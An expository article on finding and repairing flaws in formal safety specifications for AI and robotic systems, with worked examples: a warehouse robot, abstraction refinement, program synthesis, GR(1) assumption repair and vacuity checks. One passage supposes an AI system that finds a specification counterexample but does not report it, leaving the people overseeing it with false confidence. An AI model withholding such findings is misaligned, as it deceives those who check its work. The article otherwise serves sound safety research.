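# Debugging formal safety specifications by counterexample

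## Formal safety specifications and the proposal to debug them

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers have long used such statements in formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses algorithms to prove that a circuit, controller or program meets its requirements. Several research groups now want to do the same for AI systems, including systems more capable than the people checking them. Such a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so the system can still cause harm that the specification permits.

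One proposed remedy is to debug specifications the way programmers debug software. Programmers expect the first version of a program to have bugs, so they run it, find a case where it does the wrong thing, and fix it. Specification writers could likewise start with a flawed specification, search for a counterexample, which is a behaviour the specification gets wrong, then repair the specification and repeat. It is unclear whether enough rounds of repair would produce a specification worth proving anything about.

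### World model, specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named a family of these proposals and described its common structure. Each proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Their definition also requires the specification to encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

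For example, a warehouse robot that carries pallets might have to slow down near people. Its specification might be one line: whenever a person is within 3 metres, the robot moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The world model describes the floor plan, the robot's top speed (say 2 metres per second), its braking (which slows it by 1 metre per second every second) and the people. Because people are hard to predict, the model allows each person to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the verifier has to cover every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because a model that predicted it accurately would probably be too complicated for anyone to audit.

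The proof is mostly arithmetic. Braking from 2 to 0.5 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds. In that time, the robot travels about 1.9 metres and a person walking straight towards it covers 2.25 metres. So a robot that starts to brake when the person is 7.2 metres away always slows to the required 0.5 metres per second by the time they are 3 metres apart.

That works only where the robot can see 7.2 metres ahead. At a blind corner with 4 metres of sight, a person can step out and be within 3 metres while the robot is still going much too fast, and the verifier will find this. In the usual arrangement, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe it in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and checks whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the verifier typically produces an error trace, which is an execution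 that violates the property. This trace is called a system counterexample. The engineers respond by making the robot slow to a crawl at corners, and they leave the specification unchanged.

The world model can be wrong too. If someone runs through the warehouse, the assumption about walking speed is false, and the proof no longer applies to the real warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for this kind of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error probability of one in a million per step, the bound over 10,000 steps is about 99%. It does not account for the chance that the specification itself is wrong.

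### Two ways for a specification to be wrong

The specification permits a set of behaviours $S$, where a behaviour is one complete run of the robot and its surroundings. The specifiers are the people who write, judge and revise the specification. Their intent, $I$, is the set of behaviours they would accept if they fully understood each one. Nobody has written $I$ down, so the only way to learn about it is to show the specifiers a behaviour and ask whether they accept it.

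The two sets can differ in two ways. A specification is too permissive if it permits something the intent forbids, so that $S \setminus I$ (everything in $S$ that is not in $I$) is not empty. It is too strict if it forbids something the intent accepts, so that $I \setminus S$ is not empty. The warehouse rule has both flaws. It is too permissive because the robot can creep forward at 0.4 metres per second and pin a worker against a rack without breaking the speed limit. It is too strict because, with a person standing 2 metres behind it, the robot may not drive away at 1 metre per second, though no one would object if it did.

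Any behaviour on which $S$ and $I$ disagree, in either direction, is a specification counterexample.

| What the robot does | In $S$? | In $I$? | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a person at 0.4 m/s, 2 m away | yes | yes | nothing |
| Meets a person at a blind corner at 2 m/s | no | no | the robot |
| Pins a person against a rack at 0.4 m/s | yes | no | the specification (too permissive) |
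| Drives away at 1 m/s from a person 2 m behind it | no | yes | the specification (too strict) |

Only a specification counterexample shows that the specification is wrong. At the blind corner, the rule and the intent agree, so the robot needs fixing. The verifier also reports driving away as a violation, but that case is both a system counterexample and a specification counterexample. The trace doesn't show whether to repair the robot or the rule, so a person has to decide.

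A verifier reports only behaviours outside $S$, so it never reports the case of the pinned worker, which lies inside $S$. Even thorough checking against $S$ can therefore reveal rules that are too strict but not rules that are too permissive, which are the ones that hurt people. Finding overly permissive rules requires searching inside the permitted set for behaviours the specifiers would reject.

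Treating $S$ and $I$ as sets of single runs is a simplification. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications that bound a probability, and hyperproperties, which compare several runs. No single run can violate "fewer than one run in a million ends in a collision", so the specifiers would have to judge a whole distribution of runs. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that harm is a vague predicate, with edge cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed, so $I$ has no sharp boundary. The simplification matters little for a rule like the robot's.

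### Cheap proofs, expensive specifications

Advocates of verified AI have a good answer to the worry that a proof about a powerful AI system would be far too long for a person to follow. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so an untrusted AI system can search for the proof, and people need to understand only the checker.

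The specification gets no such help. "$S$ matches $I$" is not a statement anyone can hand to a proof checker, because $I$ does not exist in any formal language. (If it did, the specifiers would use it as the specification and go home.)

This trouble is older than the current proposals. Seshia and colleagues say that writing a good specification is known to be difficult even in fields where verification has succeeded. They think AI makes it worse, because it is unclear what one would write down for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They advise specifying the end-to-end behaviour of the whole machine instead of the module's. For an autonomous vehicle, they say, it should be straightforward to specify a minimum distance from any object. That seems right, and the warehouse rule, which is similar, took one sentence to write. But a rule can be easy to write and still be wrong,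 as the pinned worker shows. Replacing the speed limit with a minimum distance would forbid the pinning, but it would also forbid handing anyone a parcel.

Writing a safety specification gets harder as the task becomes more open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast collision avoidance, which is routine to specify, with a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Learning the specification from human data is also difficult, because most data sources fail to identify a single set of preferences even with unlimited data.

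The usual solution is to specify a proxy, a measurable stand-in for harm. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy can track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a system optimises against the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues, who support the proposal, concede that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for a system with strong planning abilities. The specification has to rule out every harmful behaviour and allow the useful ones, including behaviours that none of the specifiers has thought of.

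The worry is an instance of what the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes the law as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, then a regulator sees the row and picks a column. If no column contains the same outcome twice, the regulator needs a different column for each row to hold the outcome constant. With $r$ rows and $c$ columns, at least $r/c$ different outcomes must occur, so nine disturbances against three responses leave at least three outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses: $V_O \ge V_D - V_R$. Ashby's slogan was that only "variety can destroy variety". The same limit applies to a specification. A rule with two responses, one for "person near" and one for "nobody near", is not enough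 for a warehouse whose situations call for five.

The law of requisite variety proves less about specifications than it seems to. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it a limited tautology that people mistake for a generally applicable law. Ashby would probably have accepted that it is a tautology, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment because it is a theorem about tables. Its limits matter more. Ashby gives a weaker bound for tables in which each outcome appears $k$ times in a column, where the minimum variety drops by a further $\log k$. If a regulator can always stop the robot, and a stopped robot is always safe, then the "stop" column holds the same outcome in every row and the bound falls to zero. So the law does not show that a simple specification must be unsafe, since a crude rule can be safe by forbidding nearly everything. The law does count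 against a simple specification that must also allow useful work, because too much strictness would defeat its purpose.

### Start with a wrong one and repair it

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection briefly, at the end of their discussion of specifications, by proposing to improve specifications over time rather than get them right the first time. They argue that progress in AI should make good specifications easier to create, because AI systems could suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and generate examples of cases where two candidates differ. They give no algorithm or experiment, but the last of these suggestions is concrete enough to work through.

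Let candidate A be the warehouse rule as it stands. Candidate B applies the speed limit only while the robot and the person are getting closer. A program searches for a run that one candidate permits and the other forbids, which is the kind of question verifiers already answer, and it comes back with the robot driving away at 1 metre per second from a person 2 metres behind it. A specifier looks at this one run and gives a verdict: acceptable. That eliminates A. Whatever the verdict had been, one of the two would have gone, since they disagree about the case and only one can be right about it. And the specifier never had to read a formula. (How many verdicts it takes to get from a large set of candidates to a single one is a separate matter.)

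Comparing candidate specifications exposes only the flaws they do not share. A and B both permit the robot to pin a worker against a rack at 0.4 metres per second, so comparing them will never reveal that flaw. Before a comparison can reveal it, a person or an AI system has to suggest a candidate C that limits contact force.

A program can criticize a single candidate specification without comparing it to a rival. It derives consequences of the draft and shows the specifiers those they are least likely to have expected. For instance, the warehouse rule permits the robot to park across a fire exit for an hour, which its author may well not have noticed. But to predict what would surprise the author, the program needs a rough model of the author's intent, and it will miss problems that the model doesn't capture.

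The suggestion has since become a funded engineering aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the May 2026 version of the thesis behind a programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The goal in the first version, from 2024, was to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. The programme has turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and has moved £18 million from training models to building tools that AI agents can use to produce verified work at scale.

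Success at that would make the specification problem more prominent. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If machines write the proofs and a small program checks them, people still have to trust the statement proved and the assumptions behind it. She therefore asks for auditing tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, for tools that help people put half-formed requirements into words, and for workflows in which teams revise specifications as they learn more. She also notes that a specification embodies choices about acceptable risk, on which the people affected may differ, so the warehouse manager and the warehouse workers may not have the same $I$.

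The programme wants to see these capabilities developed, so they are not yet evidence that the method works. Ammann also lists as an open question how much AI systems can help, since that depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Alignment and reliability matter more for specifications than for proofs. The checker rejects a bad proof, but no similar check reveals a counterexample that an AI system found and didn't report, so the specifiers would go on believing the draft is better than it is.

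### The loop and its assumptions

Together, these suggestions describe a refinement loop of proposing a candidate specification, finding a counterexample, judging it and revising the candidate. Whatever answers the questions that arise in the loop is called an oracle. A computer can be the oracle for whether a system satisfies $S$, but the oracle for whether a behaviour is acceptable is ultimately a person. Once there is a first draft, each pass through the loop has four steps.

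1. Find a behaviour on which the candidate may disagree with the intent. The search can return only what the world model can express. If the model represents the robot as a disc and leaves out the pallet that sticks out in front, no search will ever produce the case where the pallet hits someone.

2. Judge it. A specifier looks at the behaviour and gives a verdict. For the verdict to carry information about $I$, the specifier has to understand what the behaviour amounts to, consequences included. A worker pinned against a rack is easy to recognise. A change to a power grid's control settings that will cause a blackout in three weeks is not.

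3. Revise the candidate so that it agrees with the verdict. The set of specifications the loop can choose among, its candidate class, must contain one that fits the intent, or comes close enough. A language with terms for speed and distance but none for force can't rule out pinning without also ruling out a great deal of harmless work. The repair must also leave the earlier verdicts standing and avoid opening new holes: exempt people behind safety fences from the 3-metre rule, and the robot may now race past a fence whose gate is open.

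4. Decide whether to stop. In practice the specifiers stop when the search no longer turns up anything they object to. They are then assuming that a remaining flaw would have shown itself, and in particular that their search has looked wherever the deployed system will go. For a robot that follows fixed routes at 2 metres per second, this may be a fair bet. A system that plans better than the people and tools doing the search could reach behaviours they never tried.

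## How refinement loops revise abstractions, programs and specifications

Researchers in formal methods have used loops like this one since at least 2000, and their success is a large part of why debugging a specification sounds feasible. The best-known loops revise a simplified model of a program, or the program itself, and check each revision against a fixed specification. Loops that revise the specification also exist, but they need another way to tell a good revision from a bad one.

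### Repairing an abstraction

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) checks programs that have too many states to examine one by one. The verifier instead examines an abstraction, a smaller model that groups many program states into each abstract state. One abstract state leads to another if any program state in the first leads to any program state in the second. The abstraction therefore contains every path the program can take, and usually some that it can't. If no path in the abstraction reaches an error, no path in the program does either. A path that does reach an error may be a real bug, or may exist only because the abstraction groups states together.

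In an example program, a whole number $x$ starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step, and $x = 7$ is an error. $x$ never equals 7, but it grows forever, so no verifier can list all its values. A first abstraction might record only whether $x$ is below, equal to or above 7. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The verifier checks the abstraction and reports a path from "below 7" to "equal to 7", because 5 is below 7 and $5 + 2 = 7$.
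2. The tool replays this path on the real program. One step takes $x$ from 0 to 2, not to 7, so the path is false (the usual word is "spurious").
3. The tool looks for the lumping that caused the false path. "Below 7" contains 0, which the program reaches, and also 5, which leads to the error but which the program never reaches. Adding the predicate "x is even" separates them.
4. The verifier checks again. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd, so no path leads to the error. The proof carries over to the program.

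If the replay in step 2 had reached 7, the loop would have stopped and reported a real bug. The loop changes only the abstraction, not the program or the error condition. The replay determines whether a counterexample is real without human judgment.

The number of refinement rounds depends on the predicate. The predicate "x = 0" also separates 0 from 5 and removes the reported path, but the verifier then finds false paths through 2, 4 and 6 in successive rounds. The loop therefore needs four rounds to complete a proof that takes one round with "x is even". If the error were at $x = 1{,}000{,}001$, splitting off one value at a time would take 500,001 rounds.

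### Repairing a program

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) revises the program. A synthesiser proposes a program that works on every input collected so far. A verifier then searches all inputs for one on which the program fails, and adds it to the collection.

In a toy version, the program has a single unknown number $c$, and the task is to find the smallest $c$ such that $x + c$ is at least 10 for every whole number $x$ from 3 to 8. With no inputs collected yet, the synthesiser proposes $c = 0$. The verifier returns $x = 5$, since $5 + 0$ is only 5. The next candidate is $c = 5$, the smallest that works for $x = 5$. The verifier returns $x = 3$, since $3 + 5$ is only 8. The smallest $c$ that works for both inputs is 7, and the verifier finds no counterexample to it.

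The loop found the right answer after collecting two of the six inputs. It also shows that 7 is the smallest answer, because no smaller $c$ works for input 3. Each failure adds a new input, so here the loop must end within six revisions (with infinitely many inputs, termination needs a further argument). Every new candidate must work on all the collected inputs, so a revision can't break a case that an earlier one fixed.

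All this assumes the specification is right. If the people who wrote it also wanted $x + c$ never to exceed 12 but forgot to say so, the loop would still return 7 and the proof would still be correct, but at $x = 8$ the result would be 15.

### Repairing a specification that no controller can meet

Reactive synthesis builds a controller directly from a specification, so engineers don't start with a finished system whose error traces could help them find mistakes in the specification. For this reason, Ehlers and Raman consider it usually harder to design specifications for synthesis than for verification (*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, 2014).

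Much of the work on repairing such specifications uses a format called generalized reactivity (1), or GR(1). It is a restricted part of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite runs using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". A GR(1) specification has the form

$$\phi_e \rightarrow \phi_s$$

where $\phi_e$ lists assumptions about the environment and $\phi_s$ lists guarantees the system must keep if the assumptions hold. Both lists can contain conditions on the start of a run, conditions on every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The restriction makes synthesis far cheaper than for full LTL, where the cost can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

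A specification is realizable if some controller satisfies it no matter what the environment does. If no controller can, the environment has a counterstrategy, a plan for choosing its moves that forces a violation whatever the controller does. The counterstrategy is the counterexample in this loop, though it is a plan rather than a single run.

In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) repair unrealizable specifications by adding assumptions. Their algorithm finds simple formulas that hold on every run of the counterstrategy and uses their negations as candidate assumptions. For example, if on every run the environment eventually keeps some signal high forever, one candidate is that the signal is low infinitely often. Each candidate rules out the counterstrategy. The algorithm adds one and tests whether the specification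 is now realizable. If not, it computes a new counterstrategy and repeats, up to a depth that the user sets.

The running example is a small protocol for access to a resource. The environment controls the signals "request" and "clear", and the system controls "grant" and "valid". The system must guarantee that every request eventually gets a grant, that grant is low in the step after any clear or grant, that valid is low whenever clear is high, and that grant and valid are high together infinitely often. If nothing is assumed about the environment, it can hold request and clear high forever, which forces valid to stay low and violates the last guarantee.

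One candidate repair is to assume that `request` is low infinitely often. This rules out the counterstrategy, which held `request` high, but it doesn't constrain `clear`, the signal that causes the actual problem. The next counterstrategy holds `clear` high and varies `request`.

After a second round, the algorithm finds repairs that work. One assumes that clear is never high with request and never high without it, which means that clear is never high at all. This makes the specification realizable, but Alur and colleagues caution that it may no longer match what the designer wanted. A designer who included a clear signal probably meant it to be used. A milder repair assumes that request is low infinitely often, and that whenever request is low, clear is low in that step and the next.

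Adding an assumption to a specification can make it more permissive but never stricter. A run satisfies $\phi_e \rightarrow \phi_s$ if the guarantees hold or if the environment breaks an assumption, so each new assumption can add runs on which the guarantees no longer matter. Contradictory assumptions make any specification realizable, because no environment can satisfy them, so the algorithm discards them. The assumption that clear is never high passes this test, since an environment could satisfy it.

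In one of the case studies, a lift serves three floors and may move up only if someone has pressed a button. The designer adds a guarantee that the lift visits every floor infinitely often, which makes the specification unrealizable because people might never press a button. The algorithm generates the assumption that someone presses a button infinitely often, which Alur and colleagues find reasonable. But the designer might have preferred to let the lift move without a request, or to drop the new guarantee as a mistake. The algorithm can't make either change, because it only adds assumptions about the environment. The repaired specification requires the guarantees to hold only if the assumptions do, so if people stop pressing buttons for good, any behaviour of the lift satisfies it. Read literally, it doesn't even require the lift to be on only one floor at a time in that case.

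The second case study has a known right answer, because the team took a specification of an on-chip bus from the chip designer ARM and deleted the assumption that the bus becomes ready infinitely often. The algorithm recovered this assumption from one counterstrategy and five candidates. With a deeper search, it also proposed a repair which implies that one of the devices never requests the bus after the first step. Both repairs make the specification realizable, so someone who knows what the bus is for has to choose between them.

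Repairs of this kind tend to accumulate assumptions, some of them unnecessary. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) shows this on the same protocol. The first repair assumes that clear is low infinitely often. This isn't enough, so the next round also assumes that clear is low in the step after any step where valid is low. The second assumption is sufficient alone, and it also rules out the first counterstrategy, so the first assumption can be dropped. The paper's algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption rules out, and drops an assumption when others rule out all the same ones.

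The new method ran for 24 hours on each of six specifications. For a robot that sorts Lego pieces by colour, each of its repairs contained one assumption, compared with three to six in those from an existing method. For the largest bus specification, the new method found no repair in 24 hours. The existing method found ten, and a hybrid of the two found three.

"Minimal" here means that no assumption is redundant given the counterstrategies seen so far, so a minimal set can still contain strong assumptions. For example, "clear is never high" counts as minimal because it makes the protocol realizable by itself.

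### Relaxing a requirement to fit a system

A different loop starts from an existing system that no longer meets its requirement, perhaps because a motor has worn out, and finds what the system can still guarantee. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) does this for requirements with time limits. It holds the system model fixed and changes one time limit in the formula. A verifier finds a run that violates the requirement, the algorithm relaxes the limit just enough to allow that run, and the verifier checks again. When the loop succeeds, the result is the tightest limit of that form that the system meets.

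They demonstrate it on a model of a robot that leaves its resting place, searches for food and brings it back. The robot was required to return to rest within 3 time units. In the first round, the algorithm reported that no time limit could be guaranteed, because the model allowed the robot to alternate forever between scanning the area and moving towards food. The team decided that the model was wrong, since a real robot's battery would run out, and added a battery that sends the robot home when it gets low. On the corrected model, four rounds relaxed the limit from 3 to 20 time units, and the proof succeeded.

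People noticed that the endless search in one counterexample was unrealistic, so they changed the world model. The algorithm then used the later counterexamples to change the specification. The loop cannot determine whether a robot that takes 20 time units to return is good enough for someone who asked for 3.

For some requirements, a weakened version may not be acceptable. Andrew and colleagues looked at 419 requirements from eight case studies and found that their method applies to about 30% of them. One requires a mechanical lung ventilator to stay on for 120 minutes after a power failure. As an illustration, they consider a degraded ventilator that can guarantee only 90 minutes. Knowing the exact shortfall is useful, and they present the method as a way for designers to find it. But regulations require 120 minutes, so a proof of 90 is not enough.

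### Checking generated specifications against fixed rules

Another way to judge a specification is to compare it with one that people already trust. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes AutoSafeLTL, which takes this approach. A language model translates a driving instruction into a temporal-logic formula, and a checker tests whether a set of safety rules allows every run that the formula allows. If the checker finds a run that breaks the rules, a second language model explains the counterexample, and the first revises the formula.

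Li and colleagues tested the loop on 50 driving tasks, and only one of the first drafts complied with the rule they used for testing. The loop produced a compliant formula for 36 of the tasks, typically after about six rounds. The rest failed because tools crashed, because the loop ran past 25 rounds, or because no compliant formula existed. All 36 formulas comply by construction, since the loop outputs only formulas that pass the check. Li and colleagues judged 88% of the outputs consistent with the original instructions.

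The loop's results depend on its assumption that the safety rules are correct, and the rule in the experiment is questionable. Under this rule, if a certain pattern of turns holds throughout the trip, the car must at every moment be both driving straight for a kilometre and arriving at its destination. No real trip can meet that requirement, so a car can comply only by breaking the pattern, which does not seem to prevent any accident.

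The worked example goes wrong in another way. The instruction first tells the driver to go straight for 200 metres. After three rounds of revision, the corresponding part of the formula requires that the car either goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does. Every possible trip satisfies this, so that part of the formula no longer restricts the car, although Li and colleagues describe the change as an additional restriction.

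Removing a requirement from a formula makes it permit more runs, which can't help it comply with a rule. As printed, the final formula doesn't comply, because a run in which the car never drives or turns can satisfy the formula and still break the rule. There is an error in either the printed formulas or the check.

### Who judges the revision

These loops differ mostly in how much of the judging a machine can do.

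| Loop | What changes | What stays fixed | What a machine judges | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGAR | the abstraction | the program and the error condition | whether the error path is real | nothing |
| CEGIS | the program | the specification | whether the program meets it | nothing |
| GR(1) repair | assumptions about the environment | the guarantees | whether any controller can succeed | whether the assumptions are true and acceptable |
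| Interval weakening | one time limit | the system model and the rest of the formula | whether the system meets the new limit | whether the new limit is good enough |
| AutoSafeLTL | the generated specification | the safety rules | whether the specification obeys the rules | whether the rules are right, and whether the instruction survived |

CEGAR and CEGIS need no human judgment because they only check against $S$, which is a formula. The other loops change $S$, and each change should bring it closer to $I$. No machine can check that directly, so these loops test a proxy for it.

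A bad specification can pass these tests. One that permits everything is realizable, and every system satisfies it. AutoSafeLTL's check has the opposite weakness. It accepts a contradictory formula, which permits no runs and therefore violates no rule.

*Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (Ryzhyk and Walker, 2016) describes Termite, which builds device drivers and other controllers from GR(1) specifications. Termite uses abstraction refinement to find a controller without human help, but a person has to take over when the specification is unrealizable. The user then plays the controller, move by move, against an opponent that follows the counterstrategy, until something unexpected happens.

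In Ryzhyk and Walker's example, a mechanical jukebox, someone has left out the line that makes the jukebox act on a command to put a record on the turntable. The user gives the command, sees that nothing happens, steps through the code and finds that the line is missing. They say a typical session takes a few minutes. Assuming that nobody ever selects a record would also have made the specification realizable, but the user restores the line because they know what a jukebox is for.

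The corrected specification still allowed a controller that left the last record on the turntable, which delayed the next selection. The developers fixed this by editing the generated code, because in their experience it is usually easier to change the code than to add such preferences to the specification. The specification itself still permits the slower controller. Ehlers and Raman likewise advise making corrections by hand in most cases, because a correction has to capture the designer's intent.

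### How a repair goes wrong

A patch may cover only the case that prompted it. The assumption that request is low infinitely often and the predicate "x = 0" were both such patches. They only wasted time, because the next automatic check exposed the underlying problem.

The verifier's counterexamples don't reveal where a specification is too permissive. Suppose a warehouse robot pins a worker against a rack, and the specifiers respond by forbidding contact with anyone who is touching a rack. The robot can still pin people against walls. The verifier won't report this because the new rule permits it, so the flaw remains until someone looks for it.

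A patch can also break a case that the old specification got right. An engineer might apply the speed limit only while the warehouse robot is approaching the nearest person, so that it can drive away from people freely. If one person is 1 metre behind the robot and another is 2.5 metres in front, the new rule lets the robot drive away from the nearer person and towards the other at 2 metres per second, which the original rule forbade.

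A revision may also weaken the requirement or add assumptions until the proof passes. This can happen even when people are careful. If a system fails its specification, they can get a proof by improving the system or by relaxing the specification, and editing a number is usually easier than replacing a motor. Each step can also look reasonable. A limit can move from 3 to 20 over four rounds without a single alarming jump, and an assumption that people will press buttons is probably true on most days. To tell from the finished proof whether the specification was relaxed, readers have to compare it with the one the project started from.

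### Safeguards and what they miss

Specifiers can guard against breaking old cases by keeping a regression set of every run they have judged, stored with its verdict. They can recheck these runs after each revision, just as programmers rerun old tests after changing a program. Checking a stored run against a formula takes little computation. CEGIS includes this safeguard, since each candidate must work on every input collected so far.

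Whether a revision relaxes or tightens a specification determines which stored verdicts can change. A relaxed specification still permits every run it permitted before, so only rejections can change. Tightening can change only acceptances. The warehouse repair relaxed the rule, so the specifiers should recheck every run they rejected.

A regression set covers only the runs that people have judged. If every stored run has one person in it, a repair that lets the robot charge at a second person will pass them all. A mistaken verdict is worse than a missing one, because it makes the set reject the correct repair. Verdicts also go out of date when the world model changes. If the warehouse model gains a pallet that sticks out in front of the robot, the old runs don't show whether the pallet hit anyone, so people have to judge them again.

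Another common safeguard is to change as little as possible. Alur and colleagues generate the weakest assumptions of a given form, and Andrew and colleagues prove that their algorithm relaxes a time limit no more than necessary. This prevents needless damage to the specification, but even the smallest workable change may be unacceptable. For example, the shortest time limit that the foraging robot could meet was 20, which might still be too long.

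What counts as "little" also depends on the measure. Alur and colleagues let users restrict which signals an assumption may mention, because shorter assumptions are easier to read. In the request protocol, one candidate is that clear is low whenever request is low. Without the request signal, that candidate becomes "clear is always low", which is shorter but restricts the environment much more. An engineer who prefers short repairs will often choose ones that restrict the environment drastically.

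The most direct safeguard is for a person to review every weakening, including every new assumption. A checker can help by testing whether the revised specification permits runs that the old one forbade and, if so, producing one for the reviewer. Ehlers and Raman recommend removing each assumption in turn to see whether the specification stays realizable. A superfluous assumption often means that the guarantee it was added to support is badly written.

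Reviewers get tired and miss things. For a self-balancing robot, the existing method that Cavezza and colleagues used as their baseline produced 896 distinct repairs in 24 hours (some of them equivalent), and nobody will carefully review that many sets of assumptions. Reviewers can also mistake a weakening for a restriction. Li and colleagues printed the lost driving instruction in their paper and called it a restriction, though a vacuity check, which looks for parts of a formula that have no effect, would probably have caught it. Ehlers and Raman say their own tools can't detect when an engineer has misunderstood what the system is for, and a reviewer who shares the misunderstanding won't detect it either.

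Reviewing changes also does not catch flaws in the first draft. The original warehouse rule already allowed the robot to pin a worker, so reviewing its revisions would not find that flaw.

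## Finding counterexamples to a specification

People have to search the specification itself to find flaws that were already in the first draft, such as the one that lets the robot pin a worker. Engineers have several ways to do this, many borrowed from software testing.

| Search | What it needs | What it returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check | a specification, usually with a world model | a requirement that never has any effect | requirements that have the wrong effect |
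| Mutation | a correct answer or a working program to damage | a damaged version that the specification still accepts | mistakes already present in the original |
| Generated examples | a specification, or just the requirement in words | sample behaviours | anything the samples don't include |
| Distinguishing inputs | two candidate specifications | a behaviour on which they disagree | flaws they share |
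| Adversarial search | a specification and someone trying to break it | a situation that the specification seems to handle badly | whatever the searcher can't imagine or won't write down |

### Rules that never apply

A requirement holds vacuously if it is true for a trivial reason. Suppose a mistake in the warehouse's world model keeps every person behind a barrier, 4 metres from the robot's path. The verifier will then prove the speed rule even for a robot that never slows down, because nobody ever comes within 3 metres of it. In a vacuity check, the verifier tries to prove that nobody ever comes within 3 metres. If it succeeds, the speed rule never applied, and the first proof is no evidence that the robot slows down when it should.

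Engineers can also replace one part of a formula with "true" and check whether the formula's meaning changes. If it doesn't, that part has no effect. This test would catch AutoSafeLTL's lost driving instruction.

A program's specification can also be vacuous, meaning that any code meets it. In the programming language Dafny, programmers write a specification for each method (a piece of code with inputs and outputs), and a verifier checks the code against it. The specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it, so the specification is vacuous. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by adding `assert false` to the end of its checking code and running the verifier again. The verifier can prove a false statement only from contradictory assumptions,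 so a successful proof means the specification is vacuous.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Automatic provers stop without an answer on hard problems, so the verifier may have missed a well-hidden contradiction, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. A rule can also pass every vacuity check and still be wrong. The warehouse rule slows the robot down many times a day, so it is not vacuous, but it still permits the pinning.

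### A specification that the empty list satisfies

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a specification that does some of its job. It describes a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common. GPT-4 wrote the specification in Dafny, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It has two requirements:

- every element of the result appears in both input lists
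- no element appears in the result twice.

For the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, the function should return `[2, 3]`. But the specification also accepts `[2]`, `[3]` and the empty list. The empty list satisfies both requirements for any inputs, so a program that always returns it is provably correct under this specification.

The fault is in the first requirement, which is an implication:

$$x \in \text{result} \;\Rightarrow\; (x \in a \wedge x \in b)$$

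With the implication $\Rightarrow$, the specification forbids elements in the result that aren't in both lists, but it still allows the program to leave out elements that are. Replacing the implication with the equivalence $\Leftrightarrow$ fixes this, because then an element is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The reviewers presumably knew what the function was for and assumed the formula also required the result to include every shared element.

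Lahiri proposes two measures that can catch this automatically, using a test suite of inputs paired with correct outputs. A specification is sound with respect to the suite if it accepts every pair, and an unsound one is too strict. Its completeness is the fraction of wrong outputs it rejects when they replace the correct ones in the suite. A specification that accepts any of these wrong outputs is incomplete, which means it is too permissive.

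Here is how the two versions do on one test with four wrong outputs:

| Output for `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| `[2, 3]` (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| `[2, 3, 5]` | rejects | rejects |
| `[2, 2, 3]` | rejects | rejects |
| `[2]` | accepts | rejects |
| `[]` | accepts | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test. The original rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%, and the repaired version scores 100%.

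The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs someone tries. With only `[2, 3, 5]` and `[2, 2, 3]`, the original specification would also have scored 100%. For this reason, Lahiri wants the wrong outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. The score also depends on what counts as wrong. Neither version specifies the order of the elements, so if someone adds `[3, 2]` to the wrong outputs, the repaired specification's score drops to 80%. Accepting `[3, 2]` is a flaw only if the user cares about the order.

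Automated checks of this kind find mistakes that people miss. Lahiri reports that the checks found three specifications with the wrong label and two with inconsistencies caused by copying and pasting, out of all the specifications the experts had labelled.

### When the test itself is hard to run

Many specifications contain phrases like "for every whole number", so a computer can't check an output by running the specification. Someone has to prove that the specification accepts the output, and the proof may be hard even when the output is obviously right.

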